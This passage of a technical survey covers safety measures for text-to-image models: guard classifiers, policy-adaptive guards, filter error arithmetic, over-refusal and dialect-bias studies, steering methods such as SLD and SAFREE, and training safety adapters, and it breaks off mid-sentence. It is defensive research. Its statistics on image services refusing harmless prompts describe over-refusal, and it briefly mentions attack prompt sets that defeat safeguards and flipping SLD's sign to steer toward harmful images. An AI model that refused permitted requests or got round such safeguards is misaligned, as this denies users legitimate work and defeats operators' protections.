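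SafeVision also does better on its own dataset than on an outside one. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to find likely harmful images in LAION-400M, a web-scale collection, and kept an image only if four vision-language models agreed on its category. The dataset covers nine categories of harm: hate, violence, sexual content, crime, weapons and substance abuse, self-harm, animal cruelty, disasters, and politics. Each image comes with six question-and-answer pairs, so that the guard learns to describe and explain images as well as label them. On accuracy, their main measure, SafeVision scored 92.0% on this dataset, compared with 83.4% for GPT-4o. On UnsafeBench, an outside collection, it scored 71.4%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-4o. Requiring four models to agree probably gives clean labels, but it also removes many hard cases from the test.

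SafeVision's practical advantage is speed. It takes 0.313 seconds per image when it gives an explanation and 0.065 seconds when it gives only a label, compared with about five seconds for GPT-4o.

The choice of guard matters a great deal for the self-harm example. ShieldGemma 2 has no self-harm category. Its definition of dangerous content mentions instructions for suicide, and its definition of violence mentions extreme injury, so a photograph of a cut forearm might fall under neither. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of only 15 for ShieldGemma 2 on the self-harm images in UnsafeBench, compared with 55 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model without special safety training. Even a guard with a self-harm category can miss such images. On a set of images of people hanging themselves, Xu and colleagues measured 82% accuracy for SafeVision and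 0% for a version of LlavaGuard, which has self-harm as one of its nine categories.

### What happens when the policy changes

The main argument for these guards is that the operator can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. Two teams tested this in 2026, and most guards did badly.

Piao and colleagues took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to remove only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The resulting dataset, SafeEditBench, has about 60 pairs of nearly identical images. Human annotators labelled every image under five policies. Policy 1 permits everything, policies 3 and 4 are close to ordinary social norms, and policy 5 forbids even a kiss. The table shows accuracy for policy 1, since no image violates it, and F1 for the others.

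| Model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.9 | 5.6 | 14.1 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general model) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |

QwenGuard, which was trained on LlavaGuard's data, still flagged 84% of the images under a policy that permitted everything. Meta's Llama Guard got a perfect score under that policy but caught no violations under policies 2, 3 and 5. The general model beat all three guards on every policy except the first, where LlavaGuard was slightly ahead. Safety training seems to have taught the guards one policy at the expense of following instructions. Piao and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly by fine-tuning a model only on policy 1, after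 which it scored 100 on that policy and 0 on the other four.

The proposed remedy is reinforcement learning that rewards the model for the right verdict under whichever policy it receives. The training also used edited pairs like those in the test. The trained model beat the general Qwen model on policies 1, 2 and 4 but lost to it on 3 and 5. The test has so few images, and two policies that are deliberately strange, so this is weak evidence that the remedy works, though the failures of the existing guards are much larger.

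Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a bigger test with 2,000 cases from 265 images. They wrote 28 policies by combining seven risk categories with settings such as medical education, journalism and family apps. A medical policy might permit a teaching image with nudity that a family policy would block. To label the cases, they had three vision-language models record facts about each image, such as exposed genitals or a medical context, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Fixed rules then turned the facts into a verdict for each policy. People who judged samples without seeing the labels reached the same verdict 88% to 90% of the time.

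The most useful measure is the Policy Shift Score, which tests a guard on images that one policy permits and another blocks. The guard gets credit for an image only if it is right under both policies, so a guard that always blocks or always permits scores zero.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 | 134 ms |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 9.6 | 212 ms |
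| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1,038 ms |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5,964 ms |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 164 ms |

Guessing "block" or "permit" at random would give two correct verdicts in about a quarter of the pairs. ShieldGemma 2 got both right in only 4.5%, so it must have given the same verdict under both policies for most images. The general models did much better but still got at least one verdict wrong in about half of the pairs, and Gemini took six seconds per image.

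PolicyShiftGuard's training uses the same idea as the score. Each example contains one image with a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. Besides the usual loss for wrong answers, Song and colleagues add

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(block | strict policy) − s(block | lenient policy)])

where s is the model's score for blocking. The loss disappears once the strict policy's score is higher by at least the margin m. Without this term, the same model's F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. Training the model to reason at length before answering also gave worse results than training it to answer at once.

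The gain doesn't carry over fully to new rules. The 7B model had an F1 of 86.8 on policies from the family used in training and 67.0 on held-out policies. Before relying on the guard under a rewritten policy, an operator should therefore test it on images whose verdict ought to change.

### One million prompts

A filter's precision depends on how common harmful prompts are, and they are much rarer in ordinary use than in a benchmark. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 prompts are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It blocks 9,000 harmful prompts and 19,800 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

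The same arithmetic applies to the guards. ShieldGemma 2 had 80.3% precision on violence in a test where 32% of the images were violent. Together with its recall, that implies a false-alarm rate of about 10% on acceptable images. At that rate, its precision would be about 8% if only 1% of images were violent. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on real traffic, because many acceptable images in the test were borderline and most ordinary requests are not.

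Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a stricter setting caught 95% of harmful prompts but flagged 5% of harmless ones, the filter would stop another 500 harmful prompts and block another 29,700 harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the category of content, so an operator might well accept it to block sexual images of children but not to block cartoon violence.

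How a second filter changes the numbers depends on how the operator combines the two. The table assumes that both filters have the same error rates and that their errors are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Harmful stopped | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| Two filters, block if either flags | 9,900 | 100 | 39,204 |
| Two filters, block only if both flag | 8,100 | 1,900 | 396 |

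A prompt filter followed by an image filter normally uses the "either" rule, which blocks a request if either filter flags it. This rule misses less harmful content but blocks more harmless requests. The "both" rule, which blocks a request only if both stages flag it, suits a filter that needs little compute followed by a judge that needs much more. The judge then checks only the 28,800 flagged prompts instead of a million, and it releases nearly all of the harmless ones.

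Real filters tend to make some of the same errors. If the second filter caught only half of what the first one missed, the "either" rule would let through 500 harmful prompts instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that filters do overlap in what they miss. With their four filters combined on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 8.9% of prompts still produced risky images. Based on how each filter performed alone, that figure would have been only about 2% if their misses had been unrelated.

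Two filters may miss the same content because both are built on CLIP and share its blind spots, or because both learned from the same model's labels. Some content may also fall outside both filters' categories, as logos did for NSFW-I and Q16. False alarms can overlap too. A surgical diagram may trip a text filter with the word "incision" and an image filter with its red tissue. When this happens, adding the second filter causes few new false blocks, but blocking only when both filters flag a request won't let the diagram through. An operator can measure the overlap only by running both filters on the same labelled requests and counting the errors they share.

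### Harmless requests that get refused

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured over-refusal in five image services. Its benchmark has 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft. Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted most of them from questions that language models tend to refuse wrongly. It also removed harmful prompts, and people who checked samples agreed with at least 92% of its "harmless" labels in every category. To keep the prompts difficult, Cheng and colleagues kept only those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. They then rewrote a subset into 1,785 openly harmful prompts for comparison.

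The table gives refusal rates over all nine categories and for self-harm alone.

| Service | Harmless, all | Harmful, all | Harmless, self-harm | Harmful, self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 18.0% | 54.0% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 10.0% | 57.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 35.0% | 92.4% |
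| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.1% |

Across services and categories, more safety generally came with more over-refusal (rank correlation 0.898), but the trade-off isn't fixed. Through its API, DALL-E 3 refused more of the harmful prompts and fewer of the harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, which Cheng and colleagues credit to its language-model text filter. FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on an image checker, was strict about violence and nudity but refused only 10% of harmful prompts about individuals' privacy. A filter that checks only the image often can't distinguish a privacy violation from an ordinary picture.

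Some results suggest defects. In the illegal-activities category, the DALL-E 3 website refused 74% of harmless prompts and 67% of harmful ones. It refused a prompt for a video-game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted one for a realistic scene on the same subject in a warehouse.

These rates come from prompts selected to provoke refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The tested versions of the services are also several versions old. Not every refusal was clearly wrong, because a panel of three vision-language models classified as harmful 10.8% of the images Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced from the harmless prompts.

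To reduce refusals, Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting the harmless prompts to sound safer. For prompts related to illegal activities, this cut Imagen 3's refusals from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. The researchers also show how an operator can generate a version of the benchmark for its own policy. This lets the operator see, before users complain, how many more harmless prompts a stricter threshold would refuse, though it doesn't reduce refusals by itself.

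### The same request in another dialect

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) took 2,216 harmful prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt and 2,400 harmless ones based on COCO captions. They had GPT-5.4 translate each into five varieties of English, which gave 23,080 dialect prompts, and ran three text filters on every version. The table shows the percentage of prompts each filter flagged.

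| Filter and prompts | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Singaporean | Indian | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmful | 71.6 | 88.1 | 76.1 | 74.1 | 69.4 | 73.2 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | 15.6 | 32.4 | 43.8 | 21.3 | 15.7 | 8.0 |
| Latent Guard, harmful | 37.3 | 52.4 | 45.2 | 41.9 | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| Latent Guard, harmless | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation, harmful | 30.0 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 25.4 |

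OpenAI's moderation service flagged at most 0.3% of the harmless prompts in every variety. Its recall is low partly because the harmful set includes logos and political figures, which the service isn't designed to catch.

NSFW-T has the most serious problem. It flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English and 43.8% in Chicano English. In the million-prompt example, the standard English rate would mean about 154,000 wrongly blocked requests. The score for one harmless description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the wording changed to African American English. OpenAI's service instead missed more harmful prompts in dialect than in standard English, though the differences were under five percentage points.

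Unusual spelling might confuse any filter, so Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until CLIP's text vectors had moved as far as they did in the dialect versions. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate, so it was reacting to something specific in the dialects. The evidence of dialect bias is weaker for Latent Guard. It flagged harmful prompts more often when they were in dialect, which Kim and colleagues count as a bias, but those flags were correct. The real problem is its higher false-alarm rate for African American English, and typos alone reproduced about three quarters of that increase.

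To fix this, they propose balancing the training data. When they trained a DistilBERT filter like NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false-alarm rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. With equal amounts of all six varieties, the gap disappeared. Even 1% of dialect examples reduced it to about 0.1 points. At 0.5%, the gap was 5.2 points, and drawing equal numbers from each group during training lowered it to 3.0. A more complex method that focuses on the worst-performing group lowered it to 2.9, no real improvement over equal sampling.

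Adding a few dialect examples takes little effort, so an operator with its own text classifier has little reason not to. But the fix would probably be less complete in deployment than it appears here. The filter was almost 100% accurate with balanced data, which suggests that benchmark prompts and photo captions are easy to tell apart. Also, no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, so real users' prompts could produce a larger or smaller gap.

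## Steering a frozen model away from harmful content

Steering changes what a model draws without changing its weights. A steered model asked for a photograph of someone cutting their arm might return a photograph of an uninjured person, whereas a filter can only permit or block the request.

### Pushing the noise prediction away from a concept

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, extends classifier-free guidance, the formula that exaggerates a prompt's effect on the predicted noise. SLD adds a third prediction, made with a text S that names the harmful content. The default text has 20 terms, including "suicide", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons". At each step the system computes

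ε̄ = ε(z, ∅) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ)

γ = μ · (ε(z, S) − ε(z, ∅))

The factor μ has its own value for every number in the latent. It is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the harmful text's prediction by at least a threshold λ, so SLD leaves those numbers alone. Elsewhere it is the strength setting s_S times the gap between the two predictions, capped at 1. (The paper prints "max" where this cap requires "min".)

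In the earlier example, the network predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and a guidance scale of 4.5 gave a result of 0.65. Suppose the prediction for the harmful text is 0.32. At a strength of 1,000, μ reaches its cap and γ is 0.12. The result is then 0.2 + 4.5 × (0.1 − 0.12) = 0.11. If the prediction for the harmful text were 0.15 and λ were 0.01, the result would stay at 0.65.

The first denoising steps fix the layout of the picture, so SLD doesn't steer during an initial warm-up period. With a longer warm-up, steering changes details and preserves the composition. A momentum term carries part of the earlier correction into later steps. It builds up even during the warm-up, which helps with harmful content that already fills much of the picture by the time steering starts.

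| Setting | Warm-up steps | Strength s_S | Threshold λ | Unsafe-image rate on I2P | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

The weak setting removes superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries. On nudes, the medium setting tends to add a bikini, and the stronger ones something closer to a dress. On I2P's self-harm prompts, the maximum setting reduced the share of unsafe images from 40% to 7%, and that 7% is within the detector's false-alarm rate.

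SLD also reduces nudity that the prompt didn't request. When Schramowski and colleagues prompted the model with the names of 50 countries, each followed by "body", 35% of the images generated without SLD showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. SLD's strong setting cut these rates to about 9% and 12%.

A simpler method is to use a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the harmful text. It left 18% of I2P images unsafe, about the same as the medium setting. But it has no finer controls, and it prevents users from writing their own negative prompts.

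### Taking the harmful direction out of the text

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) changes the text embedding instead. The operator lists phrases for a harmful concept, and the method treats the subspace spanned by their embeddings as harmful.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and the harmful concept lay along the horizontal axis. The prompt has three words: "bleeding" at (0.9, 0.3), "arm" at (0.3, 0.7) and "photograph" at (0.1, 0.9). SAFREE leaves out each word in turn, averages the other two, and measures how far this average is from the axis. The distance is 0.8 without "bleeding", 0.6 without "arm" and 0.5 without "photograph". A word counts as harmful if leaving it out gives a distance more than 1% above the mean of the other distances. Only "bleeding" qualifies, since its distance of 0.8 exceeds 0.55, the mean of the other two, by more than 1%. SAFREE then removes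 the horizontal part of "bleeding", which turns (0.9, 0.3) into (0, 0.3), and leaves the other two words unchanged.

With real embeddings, the replacement for a harmful word p is

p_proj = P_I (I − P_C) p

P_C projects onto the harmful subspace, so I − P_C removes the component in that subspace. P_I then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's own averages, to keep it close to text that the model can interpret. Projecting with P_I changes nothing in the two-dimensional example, but in a real embedding it can put back a little of the harmful direction.

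SAFREE uses the new embedding for only some of the denoising steps, and for more of them when the projection has changed the prompt a lot. With the published settings, it always uses the new embedding for between 5 and 9 steps. SAFREE also weakens some of the network's coarse features, which carry layout and colour.

Yoon and colleagues tested how well their method blocks nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On I2P, it cut the rate of unsafe images from 17.8% to 3.4%, while SLD at its max setting reached 11.5%. Prompts built to defeat safety measures were much harder to block, and on one such set, MMA-Diffusion, the rate fell only from 95.7% to 58.5%. The method also worked on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 without retraining, cutting the success rate of another attack, P4D, from about 71% to 28%.

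SAFREE sets its correction before there is an image to check. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* instead adjusts the text embedding during generation, using a safety score for the expected final image.

### Rewriting the prompt

A language model can also rewrite the prompt in ordinary words. VALOR, introduced in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), first checks whether a prompt needs rewriting. It looks for banned words, similarity to a set of unsafe phrases, and inappropriate combinations, such as pole dancing in a parliament. It also uses a grammar parser to find prohibitions, because an image model given "naked running is forbidden" may draw naked runners.

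If any check finds a problem, the language model rewrites the prompt following instructions for that type of problem. VALOR then checks the picture. If it is unsafe, VALOR generates another with a phrase such as "in illustration style" added to the prompt.

On I2P's sexual prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 92.7% of VALOR's images were safe, compared with 67.9% for the unprotected model, 92.2% for SAFREE and 91.8% for SLD's max setting. VALOR did better than the other two methods on ordinary pictures, where its CLIP score on COCO captions matched the unprotected model's. The checks matter mainly because they help preserve ordinary pictures. In a test of prompts that violate social norms, rewriting every prompt gave 97.3% safe images, compared with 96.8% for the full system, but it also altered every harmless prompt.

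The rewriting can be crude. VALOR's general instructions forbid the word "suicide", so someone making a suicide-prevention poster could lose its subject.

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, try to change as little of the prompt as possible. They start from a simple bound. For any prompt,

unsafe rate after ≥ unsafe rate before − TV

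where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new systems give to any set of pictures. To reduce a prompt's unsafe rate from 50% to 10%, a system must therefore shift at least 40% of the probability to other pictures. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't require any change to harmless ones.

Their method has a language model propose several rewrites c′ of the prompt c, and picks the one with the lowest value of

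d(c, c′) + α · max(0, u(c′) − τ)

Here d is the angle between the two prompts' sentence embeddings, u is the language model's estimate of the risk, α is the weight of the penalty, and τ is the risk the operator tolerates. The system repeats the search until the estimate is below τ. It then generates a picture, has a vision-language judge score it against τ, and tries again if the picture fails. After the last attempt, the published algorithm returns the picture even if it fails, so an operator would want to block it instead.

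| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51% | 36% | 52% |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| SAFREE | 9% | 9% | 11% |
| Prompt projection | 4% | 6% | 4% |

The method left 97.7% of COCO captions unchanged, so FID and CLIP score barely moved. But COCO captions are easy to recognise as harmless, and requests for surgical diagrams would better test whether the method leaves legitimate prompts unchanged. Part of the method's lead over SLD and SAFREE comes from its final image check, which neither of them has.

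### Changing only part of the picture

Replacing a weapon shouldn't require a different person or background. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCtrl*, add a small trained module to a frozen Stable Diffusion 2.1. One part of it compares the half-formed image with learned vectors for unsafe concepts and produces a map M of the risky regions. The other part computes a second, safer cross-attention output Z′ from the same prompt. The module then blends this with the original output Z:

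Z_new = Z · (1 − M) + Z′ · M

Where M is zero, the layer's output doesn't change. In the published examples, a gun becomes a toy and a ghost becomes a snowman.

On I2P, SafeCtrl reduced NudeNet's detections from 586 to 55, compared with 212 for SLD's medium setting. Applying the same correction to the whole image reduced them slightly further, to 48, but raised the FID on I2P from 12.14 to 20.69. The measurements cover only nudity. The map of where to apply the correction is unreliable in the early, noisy steps, so SafeCtrl acts mainly in the late ones. Acting late probably suits a single harmful object better than a scene whose whole composition is harmful.

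Azam and colleagues steer attention on the newer FLUX.1-dev. A simple classifier, trained in advance, identifies attention patterns that tend to produce unsafe images. At each step, the method shifts attention away from those patterns and runs the network again. They tested it with a LoRA trained to produce explicit images. The nudity rate on I2P, as measured by NudeNet, fell from 56.3% to 39.6%, while the best competing method reached 47.2%. This is a hard test, but the remaining rate is high.

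### When steering directions conflict

SLD's default text puts every kind of harm into one list, on the assumption that a single direction leads away from all of them. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *When Safety Collides*. They ran SLD with the terms for different harm categories on 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark for video generators. The table shows the unsafe-image rates.

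| Steering away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from hate reduced violence but made sexual images slightly more common. Combining all the categories kept both rates no higher than the unprotected model's, but lost most of the protection against sexual images.

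A two-dimensional example shows how both effects can arise. Suppose the direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (−0.4, 0.9). Moving away from hate means subtracting its vector, which adds 0.4 in the sexual direction. The average of the two vectors is (0.3, 0.45), so steering away from the average reduces the push against sexual content from 1 to 0.3. SLD encodes all the terms as one text instead of averaging vectors, so some of the loss may be simple dilution.

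The evidence that steering weakens on sexual prompts when it covers all categories is much stronger than the evidence that it can increase a harm. With 500 prompts, a rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is close to what chance could produce. The rise recurred when Xiang and colleagues used SAFREE, but it almost vanished with a more detailed list of terms and didn't appear on Stable Diffusion 3. The weakening on sexual prompts appeared in all of these tests. It was smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, where 18.2% of images were unsafe when steering used the terms for all categories, compared with 7.8% when it used the sexual terms alone.

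Their remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), uses one category at a time. At every denoising step it computes a direction for each category h_i and another for the prompt:

g_i = ε(z, h_i) − ε(z, ∅), g_p = ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)

CASG picks the category whose direction has the smallest angle to the prompt's direction and runs SLD with only that category's terms. The choice can change from step to step as the picture forms. With SAFREE, CASG picks the category whose subspace contains the largest part of the prompt's embedding.

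The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and an image counted as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. ESD, UCE and RECE are erasure methods that change the weights, and AlignGuard is a trained safety adapter.

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 42.2% | 58.3% | 52.3% | 28.2% | – | 31.43 |
| ESD | 42.0% | 57.4% | 50.6% | 28.1% | 38.15 | 31.35 |
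| UCE | 26.7% | 28.2% | 33.0% | 19.4% | 77.41 | 29.12 |
| RECE | 21.5% | 18.9% | 22.3% | 8.6% | 67.35 | 27.67 |
| AlignGuard | 13.7% | 24.0% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 49.64 | 30.61 |
| SAFREE | 20.0% | 41.5% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 43.78 | 30.53 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 11.8% | 46.25 | 30.35 |
| SLD, max setting | 12.7% | 25.2% | 15.7% | 7.1% | 52.11 | 29.22 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 3.9% | 52.00 | 29.36 |

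SLD with CASG had the lowest unsafe-image rate on all four sets, with almost the same image quality as SLD alone. Its largest gain over SLD was 15.4 percentage points, on T2VSafetyBench, but much of that gain depends on the default wording of the term list. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the terms with synonyms, plain SLD's unsafe-image rate fell from 25.2% to 14.8%, and CASG's lead shrank to 4.2 points. Operators should therefore try several term lists before adding anything more complex.

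Choosing the category only once, from the prompt, worked less well. When GPT-4o made the choice, SLD's rate was 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench but 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, which was worse than not choosing a category. A prompt that combines two harms could also be difficult for CASG, because each step suppresses only one.

SLD does better than SAFREE here but worse in the tests by Yoon and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues compared the two methods' unsafe-image rates only for nudity. Lee and colleagues may have used a weaker version of SLD, because they report 19% for it on I2P, the same rate Schramowski and colleagues measured at SLD's medium setting.

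### Time per image

Ordinary guidance runs the network twice per step, and SLD runs it three times. Using 100 steps per image on an A6000 graphics card, Yoon and colleagues measured 9.82 seconds per image for SLD and 9.85 for SAFREE. A model with edited weights took about 6.8 seconds, because it needs no extra work during generation.

CASG adds little running time to SAFREE but a lot to SLD, because SLD needs a separate prediction for each category at every step. Xiang and colleagues used a faster H100 card and 50 steps.

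| Method | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| SAFREE | 3.9 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 3.98 |
| SLD | 4.0 |
| SLD with CASG, 2 categories | 5.0 |
| SLD with CASG, 7 categories | 10.3 |

A service that made a million images a day, one at a time, would need about 73 more H100s to cover the extra 6.3 seconds per image. VALOR added between 0.6 and 2.5 seconds per prompt, depending mostly on the language model. Prompt projection can take longer on difficult prompts because each failed attempt requires another search and image.

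### Why steering doesn't protect published weights

All of these methods run in the software around the model. An operator can therefore change SLD's list of terms in seconds without retraining, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering, including SafeCtrl's trained module, just as they can leave out a filter.

Schramowski and colleagues warn that changing the sign of SLD's correction would steer a model towards harmful content. Azam and colleagues assume a trusted operator, since anyone who controls their method could use it to produce unsafe images or censor harmless ones.

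## Training an adapter for one harm category

With a category adapter, the model draws something harmless when it gets a harmful request, so generation needs no extra predictions at each step. To make an adapter for self-harm, for example, a developer has to collect harmful requests, decide what the model should draw instead, and train a LoRA until the model draws that.

### Writing the prompts and their safe twins

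The first step is to write prompts that make the base model produce self-harm images. Liu and colleagues used the prompts in CoProV2 for their safety adapter, AlignGuard. One of the self-harm prompts describes a girl cutting herself with a razor, which fits the category, but another describes a woman's back with scars from a whip, which isn't self-harm. Someone should therefore check the prompts against the written rule for the category. Some prompts should also avoid naming the act, because innocent wording can lead to the same picture.

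Each harmful prompt then needs a safe twin, a prompt for the same scene without the harm. For "a person cutting their arm in a dim bathroom", a good twin would be "a person washing their arm in a dim bathroom". The person, the room and the light stay the same, so the injury is the only difference the adapter can learn. "A family laughing on a beach" is just as safe, but it would teach the adapter to replace the whole scene. CoProV2's "very positive" twins can differ this much from their harmful prompts.

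Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, give three rules for writing twins. They wrote them for a steering method, but the rules suit adapters equally well:

1. Find the phrase that carries the risk.
2. If the harm sits in that phrase alone, replace only the phrase. Otherwise, rewrite the prompt cautiously and keep the context.
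3. Discard the pair if the twin is still unsafe, brings in another kind of harm, or changes the main content of the scene.

A twin can also be too close to the original. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares seven replacements for the same erased concept, including a synonym, an unrelated concept and an empty prompt. Closely related concepts best preserved the model's other concepts. A synonym also preserved them, but it was the least effective at erasing. "A person scratching their arm" would probably erase poorly for the same reason.

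It isn't clear how many pairs a category needs. CoProV2's training set has about 2,200 per category if they are evenly spread. When Liu and colleagues trained on only part of the data, the unsafe-image rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 10% with a tenth of the pairs, 16% with a quarter, 17% with half and 7% with all of them. The smallest set beat the two middle ones, so the choice of pairs or chance variation in training may matter as much as the number, although Liu and colleagues conclude that more data helps. A narrow concept needs far less data than a category such as self-harm, which takes many forms. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) used 200 prompts and 1,000 images to remove a single cartoon character or a famous cat from Stable Diffusion.

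### Generating both images

The base model generates a picture for each prompt in the pair. Starting both from the same random noise should help keep their layouts similar. The base model can already produce the safe picture, so training on it is unlikely to teach the adapter a new style.

The developer should then check that the harmful prompt produced a harmful picture and that its twin didn't. CoProV2's harmful prompts produced an unsafe image only 43% of the time, so without this check, many pairs would train the adapter to prefer one harmless picture over another.

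Editing an unsafe image can produce a closer safe match than generating one from a second prompt. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAIR, a method that generates unsafe images with Stable Diffusion and keeps only those in which a classifier finds the target content. An editing model then changes only that content, for example by putting clothes on a nude person, and the method discards pairs whose images differ too much in structure. For self-harm, the editor would have to remove the wound and the blade without moving the arm, and a person should probably check the results.

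None of this is possible for sexual images of children, because the developer can't lawfully generate the unsafe half of the pair.

### Choosing the layers and the rank

The layers that the adapter changes determine when it acts. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* compares two choices on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Changing the cross-attention layers mostly affects prompts that name the concept. The other layers help determine how the concept looks even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Changing only cross-attention removed Van Gogh's style from prompts that named him and barely affected other painters' styles. Changing the other layers worked better for nudity, which often appears in images when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) lists 646 NudeNet detections in the unprotected model's I2P images, 312 when the same method changed cross-attention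 and 121 when it changed the other layers.

Self-harm is more like nudity than a painter's style because it can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention it. For example, a prompt about despair can produce a picture of cut wrists. An adapter that covers only cross-attention would probably miss some of these images. Kumar and colleagues added rank-4 LoRAs to every attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including the self-attention layers. These LoRAs have about 2.4 million trainable weights, less than 0.3% of the model.

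Changing only the text embedding is not worth the time it saves. Kumari and colleagues found that this method erased a concept quickly, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring the concept back. Their cross-attention version withstood the same mistakes but did slightly more damage to related concepts.

Newer transformer models lack the separate cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. FLUX.1-dev first processes text and image in two streams that exchange information, then merges them into one. Xue and colleagues steered its activations at several depths. Steering worked best in the text encoder at first, but in the two-stream blocks once the researchers had adapted the method to a new harm category. A developer who trains an adapter for such a model will therefore have to compare a few placements.

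Rank is easier to choose. Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard at four ranks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The unprotected model had an unsafe-image rate of 51% on CoProV2.

| Rank | Unsafe-image rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 8 | 3% |
| 16 | 3% |

Ordinary images got steadily worse as the adapter's rank rose, so Liu and colleagues chose rank 4. Rank 8 seems a reasonable choice for a stricter service. Rank 16 degraded ordinary images more than rank 8 did, without making the model any safer.

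### Noise matching

The simplest training objective works on the predicted noise. The adapted model receives the harmful prompt and learns to predict what the frozen base model predicts for the safe twin. If ε* is the frozen model, ε_θ the adapted one, p_U the unsafe prompt and p_S its twin, then

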